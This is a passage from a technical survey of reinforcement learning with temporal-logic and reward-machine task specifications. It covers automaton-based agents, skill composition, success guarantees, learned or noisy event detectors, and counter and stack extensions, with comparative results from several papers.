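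$F G A$, which requires the agent to eventually stay at A forever, is harder because no finite history can show whether it will. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) handles this with limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which can change state without any event occurring. The agent triggers this change with an extra action that has no effect on the environment. Taking the action commits the agent to being at A at every step from then on, and it fails if it ever leaves.

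The software translates each instruction's temporal-logic formula into a Büchi automaton once. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*. In their warehouse tests, however, the translation took 0.35 seconds for two sub-goals in sequence and 0.42 seconds for twelve.

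### Skills joined by "and", "or" and "not"

Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, consider the instruction "go to a button, then to a cylinder, and never enter a blue region". An agent with an option for each of the three places can't rely on them, because its usual route to the button may cross a blue region. It needs a skill for reaching the button while avoiding blue. Learning every such skill separately is impractical, because three events can be true or false in 8 combinations, which gives $2^8 = 256$ conditions that a step might require.

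A skill machine calculates these skills from a few stored value functions. Ordinary action values are not enough for this. Suppose an agent needs a blue box. A blue ball and a red box are one move to the left, and a blue box is two moves to the right. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1, discounted by 0.9 for each move, the values are:

| | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| "Get something blue" | 0.90 | 0.81 |
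| "Get a box" | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Smaller of the two, for the blue box only | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Taking the smaller of the two ordinary values sends the agent left, where it finds something blue and a box but no blue box. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore store a separate value $Q(s,g,a)$ for each goal $g$ the agent might end at. The blue ball is worth nothing as a box and the red box is worth nothing as something blue, so only the blue box keeps a positive value, and the agent goes right. The operators are

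$$Q_{A \wedge B} = \min(Q_A, Q_B), \qquad Q_{A \vee B} = \max(Q_A, Q_B)$$

$$Q_{\neg A} = (Q_{\max} + Q_{\min}) - Q_A$$

where $Q_{\max}$ holds the values when every goal earns the reward and $Q_{\min}$ the values when none does. Generalized policy improvement also takes a maximum over stored values, but it has no counterpart to the other two operators.

To let the agent avoid something on the way to a goal, its state also records whether a constrained event, such as being in a blue region, has changed since the skill began. Reaching the button after crossing a blue region and reaching it without crossing one are then different goals, which the same operators can distinguish.

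For a new instruction, the software builds the skill machine in three steps:

1. It translates the formula into a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 for completing the task.
2. It runs value iteration on the stages alone, ignoring the environment, to find the most valuable transition out of each stage.
3. For each stage, it composes a skill that triggers this transition and avoids every transition with a value of 0.

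In the example, the first skill is "button, without crossing blue" and the second is "cylinder, without crossing blue".

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the agent will complete the task if nothing in the environment is random and the agent can trigger every transition of the automaton from every state. The second condition excludes environments where doors lock behind the agent. The resulting policy is only recursively optimal, so in the hallway with two coffee machines the agent would still go to the nearer one.

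They also prove that an optimal skill machine exists for every task. This result is weak because it requires only that the optimal action be among those tied for the skill's highest value. A skill that gives every action the same value meets that condition.

In the office gridworld, the agent learned 11 skills in 100,000 steps and used them for four tasks. The hardest was to deliver mail until none was left, then deliver coffee while there were people in the office, and then patrol four rooms, all without breaking a decoration. The skill machine was close to optimal on these tasks without further training. HRM, which learns one option per change of stage, learned the hardest task within 400,000 steps, but plain Q-learning and CRM, which learns about every stage from each step, did not. Nangue Tasse and colleagues got the best results overall by letting Q-learning continue from the skill machine's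 behaviour, which corrected the remaining detours.

They also tested skill machines in a video game where the agent collects coloured shapes and sees only pixels. The agent's returns were again close to optimal on average, but small errors in the skills sometimes accumulated and caused it to fail the tasks with the strictest conditions, such as "blue objects or squares, but never blue squares". For a robot with continuous movements, they showed example routes but no success rates.

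### One policy that takes the formula as input

The agent can also learn a single policy that takes both the instruction and the agent's observations as input. In LTL2Action, Vaezipoor and colleagues give a neural network the remaining formula as a graph, with a node for each operator and event. LTL progression updates the graph after every step. They prove that the current state and the remaining formula are all the agent needs to act optimally. Together, these two form the state of the product MDP again, with the remaining formula as the stage.

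Their example shows why the network should see the whole formula. Two rooms each contain a blue square. One also has a red square and the other a green one, and the doors lock as soon as the agent enters. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. An agent that sees only "go to blue" can't know which room to choose and succeeds half the time, while an agent that sees the whole formula can always succeed. Myopic composition is most damaging in cases like this, where the wrong choice makes the task impossible instead of just longer.

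A drawback of LTL2Action is that the network has to learn from examples what "until" and "eventually" mean. In DeepLTL, Jackermeier and Abate use the automaton to interpret these terms instead. A search finds every path from the current stage to a loop that contains an accepting stage. For each step on a path, the software lists which combinations of events would take the automaton to the next stage and which would take it anywhere else. For the instruction with A, B and C, the policy receives "reach A, avoid C", then "reach B, avoid C".

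The network encodes each step, then processes the sequence in reverse, ending with the current step. The agent trains on random sequences, starting with short ones, and receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for triggering something it should avoid. Given a new instruction, it uses its learned value function to estimate how well it would do on each path from its current position. It follows the best path until the stage changes, then chooses again. If the instruction is "green or yellow, but never blue" and a blue zone blocks the way to green, the agent can choose yellow before it sets off.

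The policy also receives the later steps as input, so it can learn to approach the current step differently depending on what follows, as Xu and Fekri's options do.

Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL on 16 finite tasks that were not part of the training. The tasks covered three environments: a grid of letters, a robot that drives between coloured zones, and a flat world in which several events can be true at once. DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, and LTL2Action in 7% to 100%. On an endless task in the letter grid, DeepLTL completed 17.8 laps per episode on average, compared with 6.7 for GCRL-LTL, an earlier method that learns a separate behaviour for each event. LTL2Action can't learn endless tasks because the remaining formula never becomes "true".

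### Is it better to look only at the next sub-goal?

Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, deliberately let the policy see only the current sub-goal. A network that trains on short sequences may do badly on long ones, whereas an agent that sees one sub-goal at a time never meets a sequence it hasn't trained on. Their method, GenZ-LTL, extracts sub-goals from a Büchi automaton much as DeepLTL does, but differs in what the policy learns:

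- **Smaller observations.** The zone robot normally has a separate set of distance readings for each colour. GenZ-LTL reduces these to two sets, one for the zone to reach and one for the nearest zone to avoid in each direction. "Reach blue, avoid green" and "reach green, avoid blue" then become the same problem with different readings.
- **Strict avoidance.** DeepLTL treats a violation as a penalty that the agent weighs against the reward. GenZ-LTL learns a separate estimate of the worst violation ahead and requires the policy to avoid violations wherever that is possible.
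- **A time limit.** If the agent can't complete a sub-goal within the time it normally needs, it tries another. Guo and colleagues tested this with a task that allowed the agent to reach either a spot that was both blue and green or a magenta zone. The blue and green zones didn't overlap, so the first choice was impossible. GenZ-LTL could give up and go to magenta, while the other methods often got stuck.

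They compared the methods on new tasks with 100 runs for each of five training seeds. These are the success rates on three of the tasks with coloured zones:

| Task | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach blue without touching magenta or yellow, then reach green | 39% | 88% | 97% |
| Reach green before blue, then yellow; also visit blue | 13% | 89% | 99% |
| Reach blue avoiding magenta and yellow, then yellow avoiding green, then green, then magenta avoiding blue | 8% | 78% | 97% |

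On the last task, DeepLTL broke a rule in 12% of runs and GenZ-LTL in 1%. GenZ-LTL also kept a high success rate on chains of up to twelve sub-goals, while DeepLTL's performance fell more quickly. But on the shorter zone tasks, DeepLTL took fewer steps when it succeeded, averaging about 220 compared with GenZ-LTL's 255.

GenZ-LTL also has smaller observations and stricter avoidance, so these results don't show that ignoring later sub-goals is itself an advantage. When Guo and colleagues removed the smaller observations, performance fell. Their zones also stay in place throughout an episode, so a poor choice usually delays the agent but doesn't make the task impossible. They acknowledge that because their agent completes sub-goals greedily, it can fail at a task that was possible.

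Jackermeier and colleagues tested exactly this weakness. In their version of the zone environment, all green zones disappear when the agent first enters a purple one, so it has to visit green first if it needs both. They compared GenZ-LTL and DeepLTL with their own method, StructLTL:

| Task | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit purple and green, in either order | 90% | 51% | 95% |
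| Visit purple or red, then green | 77% | 49% | 95% |
| Visit all four colours | 78% | 51% | 92% |
| Reach red without touching purple or yellow, then reach green | 85% | 93% | 94% |

GenZ-LTL succeeds about half the time on the first three tasks, as expected of an agent that chooses without considering what happens to the green zones. On the last task, the formula itself requires the agent to avoid purple during the first step, and GenZ-LTL does almost as well as StructLTL. Counting only successful runs, GenZ-LTL is also faster than StructLTL on all eight finite tasks in this environment.

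StructLTL chooses its path the same way DeepLTL does, but describes each step with a formula instead of a list of event combinations. With four events a, b, c and d, DeepLTL might receive the list "only a", "a and b", "a and d", "a, b and d", while StructLTL receives the equivalent formula $a \wedge \neg c$. Its network combines learned representations of the individual events according to the formula's structure. It then adjusts the representation of the current step based on the later steps, giving less weight to those further away.

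Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) had used Boolean formulas in an earlier workshop paper with the same title, but they used a general graph network to process them. In the later tests, a graph network learned quickly at first but became unstable as training continued.

The difference between the descriptions matters most when several events can be true at once. Jackermeier and colleagues built a warehouse environment in which the agent carries crates and vases between regions. One task was to put a crate down in region B without dropping it on the way. StructLTL succeeded in 95% of runs, DeepLTL in 67% and GenZ-LTL in 6%. GenZ-LTL couldn't use its smaller observations in the warehouse, because the sensors there don't divide into identical parts for each event. Even so, it succeeded more often than StructLTL (93% against 80%) on one task, which was to reach region A without carrying anything,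 then go to the door and then to region B.

In another test, agents trained only on combinations of up to two events had to carry a crate and a vase together into region A and put both down there. StructLTL succeeded in 96% of runs, GenZ-LTL in 59% and DeepLTL in 4%.

Therefore, if finishing one sub-goal can spoil a later one, the policy needs information about what comes next. Otherwise, a policy given only the current sub-goal is the better choice because it is easier to train and handles long instructions well. All of these comparisons used simulations with error-free event detectors.

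### Why the chance of success is hard to guarantee

An LTL formula is either satisfied or not, so the natural objective is to maximise the probability of satisfying it. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that for most formulas no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after any fixed number of steps. Such guarantees do exist for discounted rewards.

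One example has two possible environments. In state $g$, the agent has two actions. In the first environment, action 1 leads to the goal $h$ with probability $p$, and action 2 leads to a trap with probability $p$. Otherwise, the agent stays in $g$. In the second environment, the actions are swapped. The instruction is $F h$, "eventually reach $h$". An agent that keeps repeating the same action is certain to reach $h$ if the action is right and the trap if it is wrong.

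Until the agent has left $g$ at least once, it has no information about which environment it is in and can only guess. To find a nearly optimal policy with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs at least

$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

steps. This number grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, and the agent doesn't know $p$. The table shows the bound for $\delta = 0.1$, together with the cost of choosing the wrong action. The last column assumes a reward of 1 for reaching $h$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

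| $p$ | Steps needed, at least | Loss in chance of success | Loss in discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 161 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 1.6 million | 1 | 0.00001 |

With discounting, an event too rare for the agent to detect also has little effect on its return. But a rare event can completely determine the probability of eventual success, because the agent has unlimited time to encounter it.

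Yang and colleagues show that a guarantee is possible only for finitary formulas, whose truth can always be determined from the first $H$ steps of a run, for some fixed $H$. "A is true now and at the next step" is finitary, but "eventually A", "never C" and "A, then B" are not, so even the simplest ordered goal can't have a guarantee. This is true even if the algorithm can try any action in any state any number of times.

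The argument extends from $F h$ to every other non-finitary formula by using runs whose outcome stays open. Each such formula has a repeating pattern that satisfies it if continued forever, but after any number of repetitions a different ending can still violate it, or else the pattern violates the formula if continued forever and a different ending can still satisfy it. The waiting state and the two exits are labeled with this pattern and its possible endings, so that satisfying the formula again amounts to reaching $h$. In experiments on the example, several existing LTL algorithms needed more and more samples as $p$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

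The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in all environments and for a policy as close to optimal as the designer likes, so a designer can avoid it in several ways. One is to add a deadline. "A, then B, within 100 steps" is finitary, and an agent can learn it with a guarantee. In the example with $p = 0.001$, even the best policy reaches $h$ within 100 steps only 9.5% of the time, so a wrong guess lowers the chance of success by at most 9.5 percentage points. The designer can also state the smallest transition probability in the environment, which limits how long a decisive event can go unobserved. Alternatively, an algorithm can report how far its policy might be from optimal, though in the worst case it can report only that the gap is between 0 and 1.

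Replacing the objective with a discounted one is the most common solution in practice. One version, eventual discounting, discounts only the visits to accepting stages and not the steps between them. Jackermeier and Abate show that the policy with the highest return under this rule falls short of the best possible chance of success by at most

$$2\log(1/\gamma)\,\sup_\pi O_\pi$$

where $O_\pi$ is the average number of accepting visits in runs that fail. If failed runs make at most five such visits on average, the loss at $\gamma = 0.99$ is at most 0.10. For $F h$, a failed run never reaches an accepting stage, so the loss is 0. But that is because the discounted objective is then just the chance of success multiplied by a constant, so it is equally hard to learn with a guarantee.

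Eventual discounting also gives an agent no reason to hurry, since reaching A after ten steps gives the same return as reaching it after a million. Jackermeier and Abate therefore discount every step in DeepLTL, which can make the agent accept some risk of failure to save time. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a route that always succeeds after 20 steps has a value of 0.12, while one that succeeds after 5 steps with probability 0.9 has a value of 0.53.

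Episodes in the coloured zones end after at most 1,000 steps, so the published success rates are for tasks with a deadline. An agent could in principle learn each of these tasks with a guarantee that its policy is close to optimal, but none of the neural-network methods has a proof of this for its trained policy.

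## Where do the events and the automaton come from, and what if they are wrong?

An automaton-based agent needs a list of named events, a detector for each event, and an automaton that specifies the task correctly. In most experiments so far, people supplied all three, and the detectors made no errors. Language models can now write correct automata for many short instructions, and agents can learn detectors from labelled recordings or from rewards. The detector is usually the weaker part. Even rare detection errors add up over a long task, and reading the automaton doesn't reveal them.

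### Misstating the instruction or misreading the world

Suppose an automaton for "ask before you delete" allows deletion as soon as the agent has asked, but the designer meant the agent to wait for a yes. Even with perfect detectors, the agent may delete a file after the user says no. A person can find this error by reading the automaton, because no transition depends on the user's answer.

Now suppose the automaton does require a yes, but the detector for "the user said yes" also fires on "yes, I saw your message". The automaton is correct, so reading it won't reveal the problem. Someone has to run the detector on examples and compare its output with what happened.

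### Automata written by language models

In *ARM-FM*, Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write reward machines from a plain description of a task and a picture of the environment. GPT-4o also wrote the detectors as short Python programs and described each stage in words. A second model criticised each draft over several rounds, and a person could add comments.

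Some drafts needed a person's help:

| Task | Problem with the draft | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | No transition for dropping the key | Added the transition |
| Find a key in the rooms along a corridor | Too few intermediate rewards | Added rewards for progress, such as entering new rooms |
| Robot arm tasks | The arm grasped the object but didn't move it | Changed the size of the rewards |

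In the first task, picking up the key earns 0.1. If the agent drops the key, the corrected reward machine goes back a stage and gives a reward of −0.1. Without this penalty, the agent could earn 0.1 repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again. A reader could spot either mistake in the automaton, but would notice the missing transition only if they knew that the agent can drop keys. The robot arm's problem is harder to spot by reading the automaton, because the events were right and only the sizes of the rewards caused the arm's bad behavior.

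On three difficult gridworld tasks, a DQN agent with these reward machines earned nearly the full reward. DQN alone, DQN with an exploration bonus, and a language model that chose the moves itself made no progress. The two other DQN agents had no rewards for intermediate stages, so the result mainly shows how much such rewards help.

The stage descriptions also help with reuse. The policy receives the current stage's description as a list of numbers, and similar descriptions have similar numbers. "Pick up a blue key" is therefore represented the same way in every reward machine. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks completed a third that combined familiar steps, without further training.

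*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) measured how often a language model produces a correct automaton. Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, made ten attempts at each of twelve instructions, such as "open both the drawer and the window". An automaton counted as correct if it accepted the same shortest sequences of events as one written by an expert.

| Events | How the model wrote the automaton | Correct |
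|---|---|---|
| Supplied by an expert | One automaton for each independent part | 120 of 120 |
| Supplied by an expert | The whole automaton at once | 87 of 120 |
| Chosen by the model | One automaton for each independent part | 114 of 120 |

Most of the failures with whole automata came from tasks whose parts the agent could do in more than one order. Writing a small automaton for each part and letting software combine them avoids this problem. The six failures in the last row were malformed automata, for example with conflicting transitions for the same event. Software can detect such errors without interpreting the instruction.

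### Detectors learned from labelled recordings

A robot with a camera can't look up the true state of its surroundings as a program in a simulator can. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to recognise events from recordings labelled at every step with the events that are true. A person then writes a reward machine for a new task. As the agent practises in the environment, it runs the network on what it observes and uses the reward machine to compute its own rewards, without ever receiving a true reward.

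The agent uses the same recordings to learn to estimate how close it is to making each event true or false. When a transition requires something both red and triangular, the agent uses the smaller of its estimates for the two events. The same shortcut misled the agent looking for a blue box. Here it affects only the reward shaping, so a bad estimate can slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

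Li and colleagues tested tasks that were rare or missing in the recordings. In a grid with six coloured shapes, the recordings showed random movement. For a simulated robot arm, a person steered the arm so that no recording involved more than one of the three boxes. The table gives average returns, including those of a network that learned to predict the reward for each whole task from the same recordings:

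| Task | Recordings | Learned detector | Whole-task network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green, then blue triangle | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The same, as many laps as possible | 0.04 | 5.36 | 0 |
| All six shapes, red before blue before green | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Red, blue, then green, never a triangle | −0.84 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Find the green box and lift it (robot arm) | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0 |

The arm also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recording showed this. With the whole-task network, the arm learned to satisfy a mistaken reward, so it earned a high return according to the network's predictions but almost none in reality.

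The labels for these recordings came from a hand-written program. Parac and Ardon avoid most of the work of writing one by using Gemma 4, which also accepts images, as the detector. They ask it a separate question about each event, such as "Is the drawer open?", and then train a small, fast network on the answers. Gemma 4's answers were 99.6% correct in a simple grid and 85.7% correct in pictures of a robot arm. For "the window is fully open", 59% were correct, which is worse than the 64% it would have scored by always answering "no".

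Even so, agents trained with these labels succeeded more often on each of the twelve tasks than agents rewarded according to a model's judgement of the whole task. On the task of visiting six shapes in the right colour order, the success rates were 98% and 0% respectively. The agents trained with labels used automata written by experts, so the results don't reflect errors in generated automata.

### Learning events from rewards

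An agent can also learn an event detector without labels if the environment rewards it correctly for ordered tasks. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) give the agent a formula in temporal logic but don't tell it what the events look like. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it satisfies the formula and −1 when it makes the formula impossible to satisfy. Its detector assigns a probability to each event, and the automaton turns these probabilities into a predicted reward. Training adjusts the detector until the predicted rewards match the real ones.

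A single task may not be enough to identify the events. If the task is to visit A and B in either order, a detector that swaps A and B still predicts every reward correctly. A second task, "A, then B", rules out this detector. Pannacci and colleagues train one detector on 10,000 formulas, so it has to fit many such constraints.

In a grid that the agent saw as an image, the detector became accurate within the first 5% of training. On new formulas with longer sequences than in training, the agent's average return was 0.999, the same as with a perfect detector, while an earlier method reached 0.430. When the agent also had to avoid something throughout the longer sequences, its return was 0.767, compared with 0.745 for the agent with a perfect detector. In a continuous environment, no agent learned the avoidance tasks, including the one with a perfect detector. The learned detector was also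 over 95% accurate there, so detection errors were not the main problem.

In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025), the agent also learns the automaton. The designer chooses only the number of events and stages. The agent starts with an arbitrary table of transition probabilities and adjusts both the table and the detector to predict its rewards. In small navigation tasks, it generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, which learn their own summary of the past. The advantage was largest when the task included something to avoid, because each violation immediately gave a negative reward. The tests used the true number of events, which a designer might not know.

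A person can inspect the learned automaton, but its events have no names, so to understand a transition on "event 3" they must look at the observations that trigger it. The method also needs an environment that already rewards the ordered task correctly, so it doesn't help a designer who has only an instruction.

Parac and colleagues keep the event names and learn the automaton from unreliable detectors. They assume the agent knows for certain whether each episode ended in success, failure or without a result. Their method uses the detector's probabilities to draw several possible event sequences for each episode. A logic program then searches for a small automaton that explains most of them. Each unexplained sequence and each extra rule adds a penalty, and ignoring an occasional false event often adds a smaller penalty than a new rule would. The method learns a new automaton when the current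 one probably doesn't fit an episode's outcome. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handcrafted reward machines.

The rewards can be noisy too. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* describes a method that finds the smallest reward machine consistent with noisy rewards, and proves that the agent's policy becomes optimal in the limit.

### What a false event does

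In the corridor, a false "entered A" event moves the automaton to stage 2. The agent then goes straight to B, and the reward machine gives it the full reward even though it never visited A. If the task continues, every later reward also depends on the wrong stage.

Suppose the detector falsely reports A on 2% of steps, and the errors are independent. If the agent hasn't yet reached A after 50 steps, the automaton is in the wrong stage with probability

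$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

With an error rate of 0.5%, the probability is still 22%. To keep the probability below 1%, the detector could make at most about one false report every 5,000 steps.

Missing a real event does much less damage here. If the detector misses 2% of visits to A, the agent can step out and enter again, which adds only 0.04 moves to the average trip. But if the detector misses a forbidden event, the agent may still collect a reward it should have lost.

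Rare events make the problem worse. Parac and colleagues consider a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not coffee is present. Only 2 of the 108 squares in the office grid have a coffee machine. If the agent is equally likely to be in any square, the sensor correctly reports coffee on 1.83% of steps and falsely reports it on 0.98%, so only 65% of its coffee reports are correct. For an equally accurate sensor that detects the single office square, only 48% would be correct.

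If the agent also learns from rewards based on the detector, it can learn to exploit the errors. For example, an agent might start next to B, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a false report of A on 2% of steps. It could stand still until a false report and then step into B, with an expected return of

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.99}{1 - 0.98 \times 0.99} \approx 0.66$$

If A is more than 27 steps away, this is better than setting out for A, even if the agent turns back as soon as it gets a false report. Training would then teach the agent not to visit A.

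*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Nodari and Cerutti in which existing reward-machine methods were brittle when the event labels contained errors. Parac and Ardon measured this by randomly flipping labels in the task with six shapes. Flipping 2% of them put the automaton in the wrong stage in 46% of episodes. This is less than 64% partly because a flipped label matters only if the current stage responds to it.

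### Keeping a belief over stages

Instead of committing to one stage, the agent can keep a probability for each. If $b_{t-1}(u)$ is its belief that the task was in stage $u$, and the detector gives probability $p_t(\sigma)$ to the events $\sigma$, the new belief is

$$b_t(u') = \sum_{u,\sigma} b_{t-1}(u)\,p_t(\sigma)\,\mathbf{1}\big[\delta_u(u,\sigma)=u'\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if the events lead from $u$ to $u'$ and 0 otherwise. After the coffee sensor fires once, the agent assigns a probability of about 65% to having coffee.

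This update treats the detector's errors as independent, which they often are not. In Li and colleagues' example, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it, but it can't reliably tell gold from pyrite. It digs in a place that it thinks has a 30% chance of containing gold. After a second dig there, the update raises its belief to 51%, and after ten digs to 97%. But the place either contains gold or doesn't, so the correct belief is still 30%.

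The same objection applies to the 64% calculation. If a detector always mistakes one particular cell for A, whether an agent gets a false report depends entirely on whether it enters that cell.

Li and colleagues compared three ways of tracking the stage. The agents received true rewards during training but not afterwards. An agent that trusted the detector learned to reverse through a red traffic light because its forward-facing camera couldn't see the light. An agent that used the formula often stayed in the hall of a house it was supposed to clean, growing increasingly confident that the kitchen was already clean.

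The third agent had a neural network that estimated the stage directly from the whole history, so the network could learn which errors occur together. This agent did about as well as one that knew the true events. The network needed 2,000 labelled episodes in most of the environments, and it works for only one reward machine, so a new instruction would require new training. An event detector works with any automaton that uses the same events.

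Parac and Ardon keep separate event detectors and use knowledge about the environment to correct the detectors' errors. In one example, every object has both a colour and a shape. If the detector reports red but no shape, the report is probably false, and the agent remains 94% sure that it hasn't reached a red object. If the detector reports red and a circle, the agent is 84% sure that it has.

They compared this method with the other two ways of using event detectors on the task with six shapes. The table gives success rates:

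| Labels flipped | Trust the detector | Independent updates | Updates with background knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| 2% | 55% | 0% | 79% |
| 5% | 16% | 0% | 52% |

The agent also needs to know how often each detector is wrong, and estimating this requires some labelled recordings. At 5% noise, the agent did no worse when it assumed half the true error rate, but it never succeeded when it assumed twice the true rate.

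The automaton can also include background knowledge. For the robot arm, Parac and Ardon added stages recording that a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, so a false detection of an open drawer can't complete the task too early. With these stages and the improved belief, the arm opened both the drawer and the window in 98% of runs, compared with 59% when it treated the detector's output as correct and used the simpler automaton. Closing and locking both succeeded in only 53% of runs, compared with 97% with true labels.

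A belief over stages would also work with Kuric and colleagues' planner, which has one weight vector per stage. The agent could average these vectors according to its belief and apply GPI to the result, without changing its stored policies. In cell 3 of the corridor, with the corrected weights, it would head for B if it was at least 40% sure that it had visited A. This calculation assumes that the agent will know the true stage when it reaches the next exit state, so it gives the agent no reason to go back to A just to make sure.

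## Which goals does added memory still not express?

Reward machines still can't express two kinds of goal. The first requires counting without limit, as in "return as many cups as you took", which is impossible with a finite set of stages. Adding counters or stacks solves this problem but has drawbacks. The second kind sets a threshold on how often the agent succeeds, as in "succeed at least 95% of the time, and beyond that it doesn't matter". No memory helps with this goal, because the agent still maximises the average score of its runs, and the goal can't be expressed as such an average.

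### Goals that outgrow a finite automaton

Suppose a reward machine with 10 stages has to check whether an agent returned as many cups as it took. The agent could take any number from 1 to 11, so at least two of these counts, say 4 and 9, lead to the same stage. From there, the same events earn the same rewards, so returning 4 cups earns the same reward whether the agent took 4 or 9, even though it completes the task only if the agent took 4. A machine with more stages fails in the same way once the agent can take more cups than the machine has stages.

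If the maximum count is known, the only difficulty is the size of the reward machine. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) point out in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* that a designer can build a reward machine for any particular count, but not one machine for all counts. Allowing up to 100 cups takes about 200 stages, half for counting up and half for counting down. Kuric and colleagues' planner could handle this easily, because the stored policies for taking and returning a cup don't depend on the count. The planner would only need more weight vectors.

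An automaton needs only $n+1$ stages for a task that visits $n$ places in a fixed order, but if the agent can visit them in any order, it needs at least $2^n$, one for each set of places visited so far. No two of these sets can share a stage, because one of them includes some place $x$ that the other doesn't. If the agent then visits every place except $x$, it finishes the task in the first case but not in the second.

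### Counters and stacks

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to a reward machine. In the paper's example, an agent visits A repeatedly until A turns into B, visits B, and then has to visit C as many times as it visited A. The automaton needs only two non-terminal states and one counter, which goes up at each visit to A and down at each visit to C. Its rules can test whether the counter is zero, but they can't distinguish between nonzero values.

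The agent's state must include the counter. In episodes of up to 100 steps, a counter that changes by one at a time multiplies the number of states by about 100, and two such counters multiply it by about 10,000. But two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so in principle they can check any rule that a program can check.

A stack is a list in which the machine can add or remove items only at the top. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) use one for an agent that has to find a treasure in a maze and return by exactly the same path. On the way to the treasure, the machine adds each move to the stack. On the way back, the agent has to reverse the top move, and the machine then removes that move from the stack. If the agent went up, up, left to reach the treasure, it has to go right, down, down to return.

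A policy that reads the whole stack has to distinguish every possible path, but in the maze the top symbol is enough to determine the next move back. The table shows how many memory values the agent has to distinguish in different tasks:

| What the agent remembers | $n=3$ | $n=8$ | $n=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress through $n$ sub-goals in a fixed order | 4 | 9 | 21 |
| A count from 0 to $n$ | 4 | 9 | 21 |
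| Which of $n$ sub-goals are done | 8 | 256 | 1,048,576 |
| A path of up to $n$ moves in four directions | 85 | 87,381 | 1.47 trillion |
| Only the last move of that path | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Varricchione and colleagues prove that reading the top $k$ symbols is enough if all stacks with the same top $k$ symbols have the same value and the same best actions. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the agent only needs the best actions to match. In the maze, a long way back is worth less than a short one, but the next move is the same.

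The agent that read only the top symbol of the stack learned the task in mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells. The agent that read the whole stack learned it only in the smallest maze, as did an agent with counters and ordinary Q-learning. The counter agent had to store the path as one large number that it could change only by adding constants, so each move took exponentially many operations, and a time limit probably cut its episodes short. On Bester and colleagues' counting task, where one counter is enough, the best counter agent did about as well as the agent that read the top of the stack.

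Reading only the top symbol can also make an agent short-sighted, the same problem as in the nearest coffee machine example. In a delivery task, the stack listed the types of place to visit, such as a clothing store, and the grid had several places of each type. Among the agents that used options, the one that could read two symbols learned fastest when there were eight deliveries, probably because it could choose a place close to the next stop.

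A machine with one stack still can't do every kind of counting. Suppose an agent has to take some cups, then the same number of saucers, then the same number of spoons. To compare the saucers with the cups, the machine has to empty the stack, which leaves nothing to compare the spoons with. A machine with two counters can check that all three numbers match.

### Numbers, distances and clocks

Donnelly and colleagues take their rules from the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which programmers use to check the events in a running system. A rule in this language can store a value and use it later. In one experiment, the agent read a number $N$ between 1 and 10 at A, and then had to visit B, then C, and finally make $N$ visits to D. The agent learned the task for every $N$. The counting automata in the comparison failed for $N$ above 3, but only because their designers had defined no events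 for larger numbers.

The language also makes some rules shorter. Donnelly and colleagues consider a task where the agent must go to C if it visited A fewer than $M$ times, and to D otherwise. They argue that a counting automaton needs a separate branch for every value up to $M$, because it can only test for zero. However, it could set its counter to $M-1$ at the first visit and subtract one at each later visit until it reaches zero. After that first visit, the counter is zero exactly when the agent has visited A at least $M$ times, so a fixed number of branches is enough.

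A short rule can still produce a large state space, because the agent has to distinguish the stored values. If there are infinitely many, the usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning with a table no longer applies. Donnelly and colleagues also leave open exactly which goals the language can express.

*Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) adds numbers that affect the rewards but not the stages. At each step, the agent receives a penalty equal to its distance from the next target, and the stage changes when it reaches that target. The penalty can speed up learning, but it doesn't let the machine count. It also doesn't add a new kind of goal, because Toro Icarte and colleagues' general definition already allows any Markov reward in each stage.

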